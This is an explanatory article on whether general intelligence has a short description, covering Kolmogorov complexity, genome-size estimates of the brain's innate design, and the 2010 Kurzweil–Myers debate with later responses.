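# Arguments that general intelligence has a short description

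## What it means for intelligence to have a short description

General intelligence is the ability to learn and carry out a very wide range of tasks, including tasks that nobody prepared the learner for. Humans have it, since the same kind of brain can learn to farm, do algebra or fly a helicopter. Some writers on artificial intelligence hold that this ability rests on a compact algorithm, which would take a modest amount of code once somebody knew what to write. Others hold that it rests on many different mechanisms with no common principle, in which case any full description has to be long. Michael Nielsen sets out both positions in "Is there a simple algorithm for intelligence?", an appendix to his online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*. He does not think the variety of human thought rules out a simple explanation, because Newton explained the motion of planets, comets and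 tides with one law of gravitation. But many different mechanisms may have evolved in response to many different pressures, and then there would be no simple algorithm to find.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil argued from the size of the human genome that intelligence has a short description. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI, wrote in a 2007 discussion under his post *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* that the brain's core learning algorithms must fit in 25 megabytes, though he also reported that a simulation did not support the calculation behind that number. Jeff Hawkins, a computer entrepreneur who turned to neuroscience, based his version of the argument on the idea that the whole cortex runs one algorithm. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, defended what he calls a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" in *Foom & Doom 1* in 2025. The best-known opponents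 are Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, who wrote that "the trick is that there is no trick", and the psychologist Steven Pinker, who describes the mind as a set of specialised organs.

### Measuring a description

A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, so n bits can distinguish 2^n possibilities. A byte is eight bits, enough for one character of plain text, and a megabyte is a million bytes. The description length of a thing is the number of bits needed to write it down in a given language. In a programming language, a program that prints a text counts as a description of that text, and it may be far shorter than the text.

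Ray Solomonoff, Andrei Kolmogorov and Gregory Chaitin each turned this into a mathematical measure in the 1960s, a history that Li and Vitányi (1990), in *Kolmogorov Complexity and its Applications*, tell in some detail. Fix a computer U, called the reference machine, which takes a string of bits as its program and may print another string. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x:

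K_U(x) = min { |p| : U(p) = x }

where |p| is the length of p in bits.

The first million decimal digits of pi fill a megabyte as plain text, and Li and Vitányi report that statistical surveys of the digits found no significant departure from randomness. Yet Jeremy Gibbons's *Unbounded Spigot Algorithms for the Digits of Pi* gives a program of fewer than 200 characters that prints digits for as long as the computer has memory. A few more characters make it stop after a million, so the million digits have a description of about 200 bytes.

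If you toss a coin a million times and write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, the record takes a million bits, or 125,000 bytes, and almost certainly no program much shorter than that can print it. There are 2^1,000,000 possible records but fewer than 2^999,980 programs shorter than 999,980 bits, and each program prints at most one record. So fewer than one record in a million has a program that saves more than 20 bits.

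No general method can tell the two cases apart. In *Algorithmic Information Theory and Kolmogorov Complexity*, a set of lecture notes, Shen (2007) proves that no program computes K for every string. A computer can still improve an upper bound on K. *The World Is Bigger!* (2025) sketches a procedure that runs all possible programs side by side and keeps the shortest one that has printed the string so far. Lower bounds are much harder to establish. Shen shows that for any formal theory whose theorems are all true, there is a limit above which the theory cannot prove a lower bound on K for any particular string. He puts that limit at no more than about 100,000 bits for most natural choices of theory and machine. The complexity of the record of a million tosses is almost certainly far above that limit, but standard mathematics cannot prove that it is.

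This asymmetry also applies to arguments about intelligence. Someone could settle whether intelligence has a short description by producing one, but if none exists, we can't expect a proof of that. Until someone finds a short program for intelligence, both sides have to argue from indirect evidence, such as genomes, brains and the record of evolution.

Many different programs might produce intelligence, just as many different programs play chess. The thesis is therefore best read as claiming that at least one small program would reach human-level general ability, given ordinary experience to learn from.

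### How much depends on the machine

Gibbons wrote his 200-byte program for pi in the language Haskell, and a Haskell compiler takes up many megabytes. Whether 200 bytes are enough to describe pi seems to depend on whether the compiler counts as part of the description.

The standard answer is the invariance theorem. For a suitable universal machine U and any other machine V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

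K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

Shen explains the proof using self-extracting archives, which are compressed files that include the program to unpack them. Let v be an interpreter for V that runs on U, and let y be the shortest V-program for x. When U receives the combined string vy, it runs v on y and prints x. This string is longer than y by the length of v, so the constant c is the length of the interpreter, which doesn't depend on x. If both machines are universal in this way, the argument also works in the other direction, so the two measures never differ by more than a fixed amount.

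Any fixed difference in description length becomes negligible as strings grow without limit, but for short strings the choice of machine is a fundamental problem, as *LT^2C^2* (2013) points out. Anyone can rig a language to favour a chosen string. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes how to do this by copying an existing machine and adding one exception, so that a certain very short program triggers the long program for the chosen string. Similarly, one could build a computer with a complete artificial mind in its circuits, which starts when it receives the single bit 0. On that machine, intelligence has a one-bit description. The invariance theorem still holds, but the constant c is enormous because an interpreter for the machine has to contain the mind.

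The debate about intelligence falls between these extremes. It concerns the length of one genome or one program, typically some megabytes, and that length does not grow, so the size of c has to be checked case by case. It is small between plain computers. Ferbus-Zanda and Grigorieff (2004), in *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?*, quote Kolmogorov's 1965 guess that reasonable machines would give estimates differing by "hundreds of bits instead of tens of thousands". Programmers have since measured some cases. Tromp, in *Binary Lambda Calculus*, describes a minimal language whose universal machine takes 232 bits when written in that language. In a byte-based version of the language, an interpreter for Brainfuck, another small language, takes 829 bits, which is about 0.01% of a one-megabyte program.

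But suppose c is 50 megabytes because V comes with a large library of routines. Then a one-megabyte program for V guarantees only that U has an equivalent program of at most 51 megabytes, and the one-megabyte figure is a very poor measure of how much design the program contains. Samuel Rathmanner and Marcus Hutter, in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011), propose admitting only "natural" machines, those with a short interpreter on some machine everybody has agreed on. They call this a soft assumption. It rules out a computer with a mind built into its circuits, and it works well enough for the computers people actually use. It does not settle how to treat a genome, because the genome's "machine" is a living cell inside a mother's body, and nobody has written an interpreter for that.

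### What the description has to cover

The thesis that general intelligence has a short description is about a system's innate design, meaning whatever is fixed before the system learns from its environment. A full description of an adult brain would also have to include what it has learned, such as a language or two, thousands of faces and the way to the post office. Nielsen estimates in Neural Networks and Deep Learning that ten numbers for each of the brain's 100 trillion connections would come to about 70 quadrillion bits. He concludes that the genome cannot possibly list them and can only fix a broad architecture and some basic principles. In an AI system, the design includes the code for the network and its training procedure, but not the trained weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts.

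The mathematics of description length fits this division. When a fixed program runs on some data, the complexity of the output is at most the complexity of the data plus the length of the program and a small constant. A trained network therefore has a description no longer than the training program, the starting state and the training data combined. If the program is short, nearly all the bits must come from the data and from any random choices along the way. Yudkowsky relied on the same division in the discussion under *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, where he wrote that the complexity of neurons starts to grow once they are exposed to the environment, but the learning algorithms they began with still have to fit within his bound.

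A short innate design need not have a simple core, meaning a single compact algorithm that accounts for most of intelligence. Twenty-five megabytes could hold a thousand unrelated mechanisms of 25 kilobytes each, so Minsky could accept that the design is that short and still deny that it has a simple core.

A description can also be misleadingly short if it defines what an intelligent system should do without giving a program that can do it in practice. Kolmogorov complexity has a one-line definition, but no program computes it. The same is true of AIXI, Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal agent. In chess, a page of code is enough for a player that follows every possible line to the end of the game and picks a move with the best guaranteed result, but on any computer that could be built, the universe would go cold before the program chose its first move.

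### Four claims that people run together

Writers who call intelligence simple may mean any of these:

1. The program is short. Its innate design takes a few megabytes, or at most some tens of megabytes, on an ordinary computer.
2. The program is cheap to run. It learns and acts at a useful speed on hardware that people can afford.
3. The program is easy to find. People can get to it by methods they already have, without waiting for a new idea.
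4. A few people could find it, with the money and equipment that a small group can get hold of.

A short recipe can take a long time to carry out, and a recipe that is quick to carry out can still be hard to find. The recipe for Westphalian pumpernickel fits on an index card, but the loaf bakes for sixteen hours or more. A plain white loaf bakes in forty minutes, but a person who had never seen bread would have little reason to think of using yeast or leaving the dough alone for an hour, and the recipe leaves out the failed batches that came before it. Even when the search takes no ingenuity, it can take many trials, so its length depends on the searcher's resources. Suppose a baker knows exactly what to vary: flour, water, salt, yeast and baking time, with ten settings for each. Trying every combination takes 100,000 loaves. A company with a thousand ovens, each baking ten loaves a day,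 would finish in ten days, while two friends with one such oven would need 27 years.

The same gaps exist for programs. Shen stresses that the definition of Kolmogorov complexity sets no limit on running time, so the shortest program for something may be hopelessly slow. A short program can still be hard to find, since every extra bit doubles the number of candidates. A 125-byte program, shorter than the one for pi, is one of about 10^301 strings of that length.

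In conversation, it is easy to slide from the claim that the code for general intelligence is short to the claim that one person could work it out. Clark (2022), in *The code for AGI will be simple*, a mailing-list post, quotes an interview in which the programmer John Carmack expects the code for artificial general intelligence to run to tens of thousands of lines, "code that conceivably one individual could write". At forty characters a line, 30,000 lines come to 1.2 megabytes. One person can certainly type that much, but that doesn't show that one person could work out what to type. People also use "short" for very different lengths. Nielsen leans towards a simple algorithm, yet in *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* he doubts that anyone will ever find one of up to a thousand lines. At forty characters a line, that is about 40 kilobytes, and Yudkowsky's bound is more than 600 times as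 large.

Forecasts of AI depend heavily on which of the claims hold. If intelligence consists of many separate mechanisms, a forecaster would expect progress to come piece by piece, from many groups, with a good deal of warning. Byrnes expects much more abrupt progress. In *Foom & Doom 1* he guesses that a future kind of AI could learn to human level on roughly one consumer gaming GPU, and that only 0 to 30 person-years of research would separate its first impressive results from superintelligence, compared with millions in the scenario *AI 2027*. Tens of thousands of groups could then train such a system, and monitoring large data centres would help only a little. The hardware figure comes from his separate views about what the brain computes, but his main reason for expecting so little research at the end is that intelligence has a simple core. That part of the forecast assumes that a short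 algorithm is easy to find, or at least easy to finish once somebody has made a start, and he grants that researchers have not yet found it despite decades of work and billions of dollars.

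## The size of the human genome as a limit on the brain's innate design

A human brain grows from a fertilised egg, and the egg's DNA is the largest known store of inherited information about how to build one. Geneticists have read human DNA from end to end, so they know how much information it could hold. Kurzweil's case for a short description of intelligence starts from that number. Written out as premises, the argument runs:

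1. People inherit the innate design of the brain mainly through the genome, the full set of DNA in a cell.
2. The human genome holds at most about 775 megabytes.
3. Only about a tenth of it matters to the organism, and the rest could just as well be random.
4. Only part of that tenth concerns the brain.
5. So the brain's innate design fits in some tens of megabytes.

The decoder objection to premise 1 is that the genome's size understates the brain's complexity because cells, physics and the womb interpret the genome. The other premises are about quantities, some of which biologists have measured far better than others.

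### From base pairs to megabytes

DNA is a long chain of base pairs. Each base pair is recorded as one of four letters (A, C, G or T), which takes two bits. The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs, so it holds at most 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Each person has two copies, one from each parent, but they are so alike that the second adds very little information. Silva, Pratas and Pinho (2020), in *Efficient DNA sequence compression with neural networks*, note that a program that already has one human genome can use it to store another in about 4 megabytes.

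A genome's size is a poor guide to how much design it contains. *Information content of human intelligence and life* (Smith, 2006) lists genome sizes for about thirty kinds of organism and virus. The lungfish has about 200 billion bits of DNA, thirty times as much as a human. A pufferfish has an eighth as much DNA as a human, but about the same number of genes. Unless a lungfish requires thirty times as much design as a human, most of its DNA must have some other function or none.

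### How far compression gets

One way to remove the excess is to compress the genome without losing any letters. The best result up to the end of 2024 is in *JARVIS3* (Sousa, Pinho and Pratas, 2024), which describes a program that compressed a complete human genome to about 539 megabytes. That is 31% smaller than storing it at two bits per letter, but only about 4 megabytes smaller than the previous record.

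The program predicts each letter from the letters before it and uses few bits where its predictions are good. Some predictions come from "repeat models". When the last dozen or so letters match an earlier passage, a repeat model predicts that the text will continue as it did there. If it has been right h times and wrong m times, it gives its next prediction a probability of (h + 1)/(h + m + 2). After 98 hits and no misses, that probability is 99%. With this model alone, encoding the next letter then takes about 0.014 bits if the prediction is right and about eight bits if it is wrong.

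Those misses are why the genome compresses so badly. It is full of repeats. Smith counts over a million copies of one 300-letter sequence called Alu, which make up about 11% of human DNA. A short program could print a million identical copies, but these have been mutating separately for millions of years, and a lossless compressor has to record every difference. If one letter in ten of a copy has changed at random, a compressor given the original still has to store about 0.63 bits per letter. Nobody can prove that 539 megabytes is close to the minimum, but even a better program could not predict random mutations.

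Much better compression ratios appear in the literature. *MBGC2* describes a compressor that shrank 95 human genomes 208-fold, from 290 gigabytes to about 1.4. A factor of four comes from the file format, which uses a whole byte for each letter, and most of the rest comes from the similarity between people's genomes. The average of 15 megabytes per genome is a share of a joint file, and nobody could rebuild a person's genome from that share alone.

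No known compressor can shrink the human genome to within a factor of ten of 50 megabytes, roughly the figure that Kurzweil and the biologist PZ Myers argued about in 2010. Making it that small requires discarding some of the DNA.

### How much of the genome matters

An organism's evolutionary history shows which DNA it can do without. Mutations at a DNA position that matters tend to harm their carriers, who leave fewer descendants, so over millions of years that position changes less than expected by chance. Biologists call such positions constrained.

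Rands, Meader and colleagues (2014), in *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained*, used mutations that insert or delete letters to estimate how much DNA natural selection protects. In DNA with no function, the distances between these mutations follow a predictable distribution. Real genomes have more long undisturbed stretches than that distribution predicts, and the excess is a measure of how much DNA is protected. The estimate depends on the species compared. Humans and mice share about 69 million protected bases, while humans and horses, whose genomes have diverged less, share about 111 million. Rands and colleagues concluded that half of the functional DNA outside the protein-coding parts of genes was gained or lost in roughly the last 130 million years, so a comparison with a distant species misses functional DNA gained recently. They extrapolated to the present-day human genome and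 estimated that 8.2% of it is functional, with a range of 7.1% to 9.2%, or 220 to 286 million bases. At two bits per base, that is 55 to 72 megabytes. The extrapolation assumes that the total amount of functional DNA stays constant over time, which they admit they cannot formally justify.

Later work has raised the figure. Christmas, Kaplow and colleagues (2023), in *Evolutionary constraint and innovation across hundreds of placental mammals*, aligned the genomes of 240 species and compared how often each position had changed with the rate of change in old, inert repeats. They found at least 332 million constrained bases, which is 10.7% of the genome, or 83 megabytes. Ponting (2023), in *Human genetics seen through an evolutionary lens*, notes that this is a third higher than the central estimate from 2014, which he helped produce, and that the method did not account for known regional differences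 in mutation rate.

Di, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The landscape of fitness effects of putatively functional noncoding mutations in humans*, used genetic differences among living people, since harmful variants tend to stay rare. They infer that mutations are harmful in about 7% to 9% of the noncoding genome, which is 54 to 70 megabytes. The roughly 30 million positions where a mutation would alter a protein add at most another 7.5 megabytes. This method has different weaknesses from the species comparisons, so the close agreement between their results gives some support to both.

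ENCODE, a consortium that catalogues biochemical activity along the genome, gave a much larger figure, labelling about 80% of the genome functional. Rands and colleagues object that this share depends on which experiments one counts and where one sets the statistical cutoffs. As *Genomic indicators of gene function* notes, critics add that noise in the cell or faults in an experiment can produce activity that does the organism no good. The ENCODE figure doesn't measure whether the letters could have been different without harm, which is what matters for the length of a description.

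The biologist Dan Graur set a looser upper limit on the amount of functional DNA. His argument was that the more functional DNA there is, the more harmful mutations each child carries, and the more children couples must have to keep the population steady. Kever reports in *Work by UH Scientist Suggests at Least 75 Percent of the Genome* that Graur estimated that at least 75% of the genome is nonfunctional.

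| Estimate | Share of the genome | Megabytes at two bits per base |
|---|---|---|
| ENCODE, any biochemical activity | about 80% | 620 |
| Graur's ceiling, from Kever | at most 25% | 194 |
| Christmas and colleagues | at least 10.7% | 83 |
| Rands and colleagues | 7.1% to 9.2% | 55 to 72 |
| Di and colleagues, noncoding DNA only | about 7% to 9% | 54 to 70 |
| Constrained in both humans and mice, from Rands and colleagues | 2.2% | 17 |

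Applying the compressor's 31% saving to the 63 megabytes in the middle of the 2014 range would give about 44 megabytes, but it would count much of the saving twice. A good deal of the saving comes from repeats, and Rands and colleagues found very little constraint in DNA derived from mobile elements such as Alu, so the 63 megabytes already exclude most of those repeats.

There is a better reason to think that 63 megabytes is too high. Two bits per base is a maximum, which a position reaches only if selection dictates its letter completely. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, measure how far selection narrows down what a piece of DNA could have been. For one position, the measure is

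D = Σ ψ(g) log₂( ψ(g) / φ(g) )

where the sum runs over the four letters, ψ(g) is the probability of finding letter g after evolution with selection, and φ(g) is the probability without selection, here 1/4. If selection always produces the same letter, D is two bits. If it makes one letter 70% likely and leaves the others at 10% each, D is only 0.64 bits. This is the position's design information, meaning the bits that selection had to fix. Weak selection seems to be the usual case. Di and colleagues infer that about four-fifths of harmful noncoding mutations reduce a carrier's expected number of offspring by less than one part in a thousand.

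The correction can also go the other way, because a single bit may be spread over many positions where selection is too weak to detect. Hledík and colleagues therefore warn against inferring the amount of information from a count of selected sites. The figure of 55 to 83 megabytes is a fair estimate of the functional genome's capacity, but not a proven limit.

### The brain's share

The premise that only part of the functional genome concerns the brain is surely true, but nobody knows how large that part is. In *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, Nielsen says that nobody knows what share of the genetic differences between humans and chimpanzees concerns the brain, and he assumes half for the sake of argument.

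Gene activity gives a rough estimate of the brain's share of the 63 megabytes of functional DNA. About four in five human protein-coding genes are active somewhere in the brain. If the same fraction held for all functional DNA, the brain's share would be about 50 megabytes. But most of those genes are also active elsewhere, because neurons, like liver cells, have to burn sugar and build proteins. Only about one gene in eight is markedly more active in the brain than in other organs, and that fraction would put the brain's share at about 8 megabytes.

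Neither number measures the brain's design. Genes that the whole body uses also help to build the brain. Christmas and colleagues found that the most strongly conserved genes include many that process RNA, the working copy of a gene, and many that carry signals between cells in the embryo. Those signals lay out the brain as well as the rest of the body. Counting genes also leaves out most of the functional DNA, since 80% of the positions that Christmas and colleagues could individually identify as constrained lie outside protein-coding DNA. Many of these positions belong to switches that control where and when a gene is active, and a gene that every organ uses can have a switch that works only in the brain. Half of the identified positions have no known function in ENCODE's catalogue, so nobody can yet sort them by organ.

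The shares of the genome that different organs use can add up to more than 100%, because a gene that both the brain and the liver require belongs in a full description of each. The safest version of the argument therefore makes no assumption about the brain's share. It uses the size of the whole functional genome, which is only some tens of megabytes, as an upper limit.

### Why the genome cannot list the wiring

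*Neural Networks and Deep Learning* estimated that the brain's wiring would take 70 quadrillion bits to describe, allowing ten numbers for each connection, or synapse. A list of only which neuron connects to which would be much shorter, but still far too long for the genome. The brain has roughly 100 billion neurons, with about a thousand connections each. Naming one neuron out of 100 billion takes 37 bits, so naming the target of every connection would take about 460 terabytes, about 600,000 times what the genome can hold.

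The list is much shorter if neurons connect only to their neighbours. If each neuron picks its thousand partners from the 10,000 nearest cells, specifying the choice takes about 4.7 bits per connection. The list still takes up 59 terabytes, more than 75,000 times the size of the whole genome, including the parts that do nothing. No plausible correction to the functional share or the brain's share could make up the difference.

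The genome must therefore specify rules that apply to many cells at once. A rule telling every cell of one type to connect to nearby cells of another type can specify billions of connections using very little of the genome. Chance and experience must determine whatever the rules leave open. Many of the rules could still apply to only one cell type or region, so the genome's limited size doesn't imply that the rules are few or that most of them are for learning.

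This reasoning does not apply to small animals. The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons and about 7,000 connections, and a list of the two neurons that each connection joins would take about 14 kilobytes. Smith gives the worm's genome as 201 million bits, or 25 megabytes, so the list would easily fit. The human brain's design has to be general in form because the brain is so large.

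### A ceiling of tens of megabytes

The ceiling rules out any theory in which a newborn's brain contains gigabytes of innate design, which the number of synapses alone might suggest. But a description of 63 megabytes is not short in the ordinary sense. *Neural Networks and Deep Learning* estimates that English text carries about one bit per letter, and by that measure 63 megabytes is equivalent to 100 million words, or about 120 copies of the King James Bible. Like the 25 megabytes that Yudkowsky derived from mutation rates, the ceiling is compatible with both an algorithm that fits on one page and a design made of many separate mechanisms.

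To argue from the size of the genome that intelligence could fit on a page of code, one has to show that most functional DNA has little to do with intelligence. This claim has some support, since keeping even a simple cell alive takes a fair amount of design. Smith's list includes a bacterium, *Mycoplasma genitalium*, with about 500 genes in 145 kilobytes, and baker's yeast, with 7,000 genes in 3 megabytes. *Arabidopsis thaliana*, a small flowering weed with no neurons, has 25,500 genes in 31 megabytes, compared with 23,000 genes for humans in the same list.

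Much of the genetic information that does concern the brain may also be irrelevant to general intelligence. The circuits that let a newborn breathe, suck, swallow and keep a steady temperature are innate, as are those behind hunger and pain. Mice have all of these circuits too, and their genome is almost as large as the human one, so it sets nearly the same limit on their brain's innate design. Somebody designing an artificial mind could leave most of these circuits out.

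Smith estimated the size of what would remain. He followed inherited information from DNA through RNA and proteins to the finished brain, and argued that the design can contain no more information than the stage that carries the least. He took this stage to be the network of chemical interactions among a cell's proteins, which he put at either 2.4 or 32 million bits, depending on whether the many variant RNAs that cells make from each gene play a part in regulation. He then estimated that 2% of this information makes humans intelligent where other animals are not, which comes to 6 or 81 kilobytes.

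The principle is sound, because no stage can pass on more information than it contains. The claim that the protein network is so narrow is much less certain. A description of the network's behavior must include which proteins switch which genes on and off, and that depends on the DNA outside the coding regions, where most constrained positions lie. The 2% figure is even weaker, because it cannot currently be measured and leaves out whatever intelligence humans share with other animals. Without the 2%, Smith's figures would be 300 kilobytes or 4 megabytes, which is small for a brain but far more than a page.

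## The 2010 dispute between Ray Kurzweil and PZ Myers

Kurzweil had been making the genome argument for years by the time Myers attacked it. In an early version, Edge's *ONE HALF AN ARGUMENT*, he estimated that the whole genome holds 23 million bytes of useful information, less than Microsoft Word. He later used a figure of 50 million bytes. In Scientific American's *Singularity Schtick*, the science writer John Horgan quotes him as saying that the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears", because its design fits in a compressed genome of that size.

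In August 2010 he made the case again in a talk at the Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. Priya Ganapati, in *Reverse-Engineering of Human Brain Likely by 2020*, covered the talk for *Wired* and set out his arithmetic:

1. The design of the brain is in the genome, which has three billion base pairs, or six billion bits. That is about 800 million bytes.
2. Removing redundancy and applying lossless compression reduces this to about 50 million bytes.
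3. About half of that concerns the brain, which leaves 25 million bytes.
4. Twenty-five million bytes is a million lines of code.

These steps are Ganapati's paraphrase. Ganapati also reports that Terry Sejnowski, who ran the computational neurobiology laboratory at the Salk Institute, agreed that a million lines might be enough to simulate a human brain. Kurzweil is more cautious in his direct quotations. He said the goal was not necessarily a grand simulation, and "the real objective is to understand the principle of operation of the brain". He also said, in Ganapati's paraphrase, that even a perfect simulation would do nothing until somebody trained it, so the million lines covered only innate design, not learned content.

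The first version of the article said Kurzweil predicted all this within a decade. *Wired* soon changed the date, and the corrected text, *Reverse engineering of human brain* (2010), gives "two decades" and 2030, with the same arithmetic. Rennie's *How to Build a Brain Wrong* (2010) already quoted the two-decade version on 17 August, the day of Myers's first post. According to *Complexity of Intelligence* (2010), a blog analysis from that September, the one-decade forecast came from Henry Markram, head of the Blue Brain simulation project, and Kurzweil had mentioned it.

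### From 25 million bytes to a million lines

The last step of the arithmetic uses 25 bytes for each line of code, which is about right for a very simple line. The statement "total = total + price", indented by four spaces, takes 26 bytes including the line break. At forty characters a line, 25 million bytes would make only 625,000 lines.

But the 25 million bytes are meant to be a compressed size, whereas lines of code are counted uncompressed. Source code compresses well because it repeats many names and stock phrases. If it compressed to a fifth of its size, 25 million bytes would correspond to 125 million bytes of source, or about three million lines of forty characters. The conversion to a million lines is therefore right to within a factor of about three.

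The figure of 25 million bytes is much less certain than its conversion to lines of code. Rough estimates based on gene activity put the brain's share of functional DNA at 8 to 50 megabytes, or 320,000 to two million lines at 25 bytes a line.

### Myers's objection

Myers, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, Morris, objected to the first step. In *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, he called the claim that the brain's design is in the genome "utterly false". "The genome is not the program; it's the data", he wrote, and the program is the development of the organism. He said the genome contains a set of molecular tools and some conditional logic that lets cells respond to their surroundings. A brain develops as a few hundred billion cells signal to one another, and each cell's behaviour depends on its history, its neighbours and the environment. The DNA sequence does not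 list those interactions. Myers concluded that Kurzweil would have to simulate all of development to get a brain out of his code, and that biologists understood only a tiny fraction of the process.

Myers illustrated the difficulty with proteins involved in the brain. RHEB is a chain of 184 amino acids that helps to control cell growth. It activates one signalling pathway and inhibits another. Biologists learned this by altering one protein and measuring the effect on the others, and could not have worked it out from the sequence. For another protein, FABP7, they needed experiments on mice to find which signals switch the gene on in the developing brain.

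Myers also used these proteins to ridicule the arithmetic. He wrote that Kurzweil's figures would reduce RHEB to about 12 bytes of code and FABP7, which has 132 amino acids, to 8. Those numbers match a calculation that counts one byte per amino acid and divides by 16, the ratio of 800 million bytes to 50 million. But 16 is an average for the whole genome, and a working gene would shrink far less. At three DNA letters per amino acid and two bits per letter, the coding sequence for RHEB takes 138 bytes before compression.

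Myers's examples show that a very short stretch of DNA can take a great deal of laboratory work to understand. That is relevant to how much effort it takes to find or understand a design, but it doesn't make the design any longer.

### The reply and the rejoinder

Kurzweil replied on 20 August, and Myers quoted much of the reply the next day in his rejoinder, *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*. Kurzweil said he had predicted only that the brain's basic principles of operation would be understood in two decades. He said he had never proposed using the genome to reverse-engineer the brain. He had cited the genome's size, along with other arguments, against the idea that a comparable system would need trillions of lines of code. Another of his arguments was that the cerebellum and the cortex repeat the same modules billions of times.

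In the rejoinder, Myers accepted that Kurzweil was not planning to decode the brain from DNA. He said the date had never been his main concern. What bothered him was that Kurzweil had no measure of how much scientists knew about the brain, how much they needed to know or how fast they were learning it. Without those, "exponential" progress could mean anything. A penny in the bank also grows exponentially, he pointed out, but it won't be a million dollars in twenty years. (It would have to multiply by 2.5 every year.)

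Myers did not change his position on the size of the design. He argued that if a seed starts a process and later interactions keep adding information, the seed's size sets no upper limit on the complexity of the result. He compared Kurzweil to someone who counts the transistors in an Intel processor and concludes that operating systems and computer games must be simple, even though a perfect emulator of the chip would not include the game *Halo: Reach*.

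The comparison fails because programmers wrote the game and supplied its information from outside the chip. Kurzweil had limited his claim to the brain before it interacts with its environment, so Myers needed a source of design outside the genome for a newborn's brain. Interactions among cells, however complicated, don't lengthen the description if they follow from the genome and the laws of chemistry, just as a 200-byte program for pi stays 200 bytes when it prints a million digits. The cell and the womb might supply some of the design, which is the decoder objection, but Myers did not estimate how much.

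He had a better point about the repeated modules. He said that each pyramidal neuron, the most common kind in the cortex, is "as unique as a snowflake", and that a brain built from identical copies would not work. But he also said that the genome does not specify those differences, which leaves them mostly to chance and experience.

### Novella and the LessWrong commenters

Steven Novella, a neurologist, responded on 23 August with *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010). He partly agreed with both men but sided more with Myers. He accepted Kurzweil's point that some technologies improve exponentially, as genome sequencing had. But he argued that the last tenth of the genome was no harder to read than the first, whereas in other fields each gain takes more effort than the one before. His example was speech recognition, which had fallen short of Kurzweil's predictions. The example is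 weaker now, because accuracy rose quickly once engineers turned to deep neural networks a few years later.

Novella's main objection was that no brain exists before it interacts with an environment. The visual cortex needs visual input to organise itself, binocular vision needs input from both eyes to develop, and the language areas need exposure to language. He also doubted that one could specify the cortex by describing a module and adding "repeat a billion times", because each copy has its own meaningful connections to other regions. He thought the fairly simple grid of the primary visual cortex was a poor guide to the regions that handle abstract thought.

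Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, split over whether such input counts, and many sided with Kurzweil. One argued that human brains develop reliably in very different surroundings, so the source of their complexity must be rich in information, stable and present everywhere, and that only the genome was known to fit. Children also need language and company, but a developer could give those to a machine. The argument answers Novella well, because almost any lit room lets a kitten's visual cortex develop, so the room can hardly be supplying a detailed design.

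Others defended Myers. Some thought the womb might contain design that the genome lacks, or that the length of DNA might be a poor guide to the length of a computer program. One noted that 50 megabytes was less than the download size of GCC, a compiler, so even a modest contribution from the womb could be larger than the genome's.

Commenters agreed more about the timetable. Several who thought Myers was wrong about information trusted him, as a developmental biologist, on how little anyone understood. One asked why, even if a million lines of code were enough, people should be expected to find the right million within twenty years. There are 2^200,000,000 possible files of 25 million bytes, a number with about 60 million digits. Another commenter replied that Kurzweil meant to scan a finished brain and copy it, which would avoid a blind search, but agreed that the first copies would probably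 get some crucial wiring wrong. Testing could also be slow. If a candidate program had to grow up like a child, its makers might wait years to learn that it could not pick up language.

### Paul Allen's complexity brake

The argument over speed resumed in October 2011, when Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and his colleague Mark Greaves published "The Singularity Isn't Near" in *Technology Review*. They disputed Kurzweil's prediction that machines would far exceed human abilities by about 2045. According to AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near*, they argued that human-level AI needs suitable software, which people could get by understanding the brain in detail, duplicating a brain or building an equivalent from scratch. They thought all three unlikely by 2045.

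They argued that duplication takes more than a good scan. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* relates their comparison to simulating a bird's flight, for which a full diagram of the bird's anatomy would not be enough. They objected to the other two routes because of what they called the complexity brake, meaning that the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to go further. In a passage that *The Complexity Brake* reproduces, they wrote that a computer has billions of identical transistors, but evolution and the environment have refined every circuit in the brain individually. They conceded, in the essay that The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) excerpts, that the growth in complexity must end one day because the brain is finite.

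Kurzweil (2011) replied on 19 October in *Kurzweil responds*, complaining that Allen seemed not to have read his book. The blog post *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011) reprints the part about the genome. Kurzweil wrote that if every circuit were unique, the design would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, which was "simply impossible" because the brain cannot have more design information than the genome. But circuits, like Myers's pyramidal neurons, can be unique without the genome specifying each one, and Allen and Greaves had themselves mentioned environmental factors.

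A small design also doesn't rule out the complexity brake, because a short design can still be hard to find. Kurzweil argued that the overall pace of progress is regular even though individual projects are unpredictable, just as a gas obeys the laws of thermodynamics even though its molecules move at random. But the trends he cited were in the price-performance and capacity of computers, not in people's understanding of the brain. AI Impacts found that Allen and Greaves had no measurements either, only qualitative reasons for expecting slow progress. Such reasons can't settle whether people will reach a particular goal by a particular year.

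### The forecast in 2026

Kurzweil's two-decade prediction runs to 2030. Neuroscientists have since made progress on mapping brains. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of a fruit fly's entire brain, about 140,000 neurons, and in 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex. A human brain has more than a million times the volume of that cube. A map is also only a start. Biologists have had a wiring diagram of the roundworm since 1986 and still cannot fully explain the animal's behavior from it.

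Whether the forecast comes true depends on what counts as understanding the brain's "basic principles of operation". Novella noted in 2010 that the phrase was vague enough for Kurzweil to claim success at any time. Neuroscientists do not have an agreed account of what the cortex computes. If the forecast requires one, four years is a short time to produce it unless AI greatly speeds up their work.

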